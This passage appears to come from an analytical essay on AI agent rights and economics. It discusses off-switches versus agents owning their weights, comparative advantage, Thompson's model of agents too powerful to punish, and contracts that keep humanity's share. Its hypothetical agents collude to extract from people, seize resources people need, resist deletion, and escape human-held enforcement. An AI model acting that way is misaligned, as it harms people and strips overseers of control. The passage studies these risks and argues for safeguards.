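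People would also need to keep some power over agents that had rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a government could still shut down a dangerous agent after due process, because courts already resolve conflicts between people's rights. It adds that agents may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete them at will. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes giving an AI agent inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist, which seems hard to reconcile with an off-switch. It predicts that agents would remain loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other. That argument, like Hanson's argument from law, fails if agents can protect themselves from each other without human help.

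### When people have little to sell

AI agents that are better than people at every task could still gain by hiring people. Salib and Goldstein imagine an agent that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. Suppose it could repair a server using one hour of chip time that would otherwise find primes worth 100 to it. A person might take all day to make the same repair but wouldn't use any of the agent's chips, so the agent gains by paying the person anything less than 100. Economists call this comparative advantage. A slower worker can still be the cheaper one because the comparison depends on what each side gives up to do the job.

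The argument fails if the agent is short of something that people also need. If energy is scarce, and keeping a person alive takes more of it than having a robot do the repair, the agent does better without the person and has a reason to take the energy that people use. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade can produce a gain, not how the gain is divided. The agent in the example might pay 99 for the repair or 1, depending on who else wants to hire the person.

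*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers agents too powerful for people to punish. If several such agents want what people produce, people can move away from one that takes too much, so each has a reason to take less. A single agent still has a reason to keep people productive. Suppose people produce 10 a year and will keep doing so if the agent takes half. The agent can take 5 every year, or take all 10 once and leave nobody able to produce more. Taking half is better for the agent if it values next year's output more than half as much as this year's.

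When an agent has no lasting interest in people, they could produce only enough to survive until it paid in advance for more. This would leave the agent little to steal. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only when people can't punish the agent, they have nowhere else to go, and the agent cares little about the future.

Cooperation among AI agents could easily bring about the second of these. If the agents agreed on how much to take from people, people would gain nothing by moving and would be no better off than under a single ruler. All of these protections also depend on the agents wanting what people produce. An agent that values a farm's land more than its crops has no reason to keep the farmer working.

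### Settling humanity's share early

In the three-party example, people can get more than 2 even after the agents learn to trust each other, if one agent cares about them. Suppose A values each unit people receive as much as one of its own. If A gets 3, B gets 2 and humanity gets 5, A counts this as 3 + 5 = 8. If B invited A to leave with it, B would want more than 2 of the 8 they would make together, so A would keep less than 6. Humanity would make 1 alone, so A would count the result as less than 7 and refuse. B can't make more than 2 by itself, so it wouldn't gain by leaving alone. With twenty agents, though, one that cared might make little difference, because the other nineteen could leave without it.

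If neither agent cares about people, the timing of the agreement matters. Suppose all three sign a contract while A and B still can't trust each other, and it gives humanity 4 and each agent 3. Once the agents learn to trust each other, they could make 8 together by leaving, instead of the 6 they get under the contract. They will stay only if they would lose more than 2 in total by breaking it. People could ensure this by holding deposits from both agents, or by controlling a court that could seize their property. An early agreement does little to protect people if the agents control its enforcement by the time they want to leave.

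The penalty also has to grow with the economy. If every amount in the example became ten times as large, the agents would gain 20 a year by leaving, and a fixed penalty of 3 would no longer stop them. People would be safer with a claim on a percentage of what the agents produce, backed by a penalty set as a percentage of what the agents own. People would also have to keep control of enforcement as the agents became more capable than those running it.
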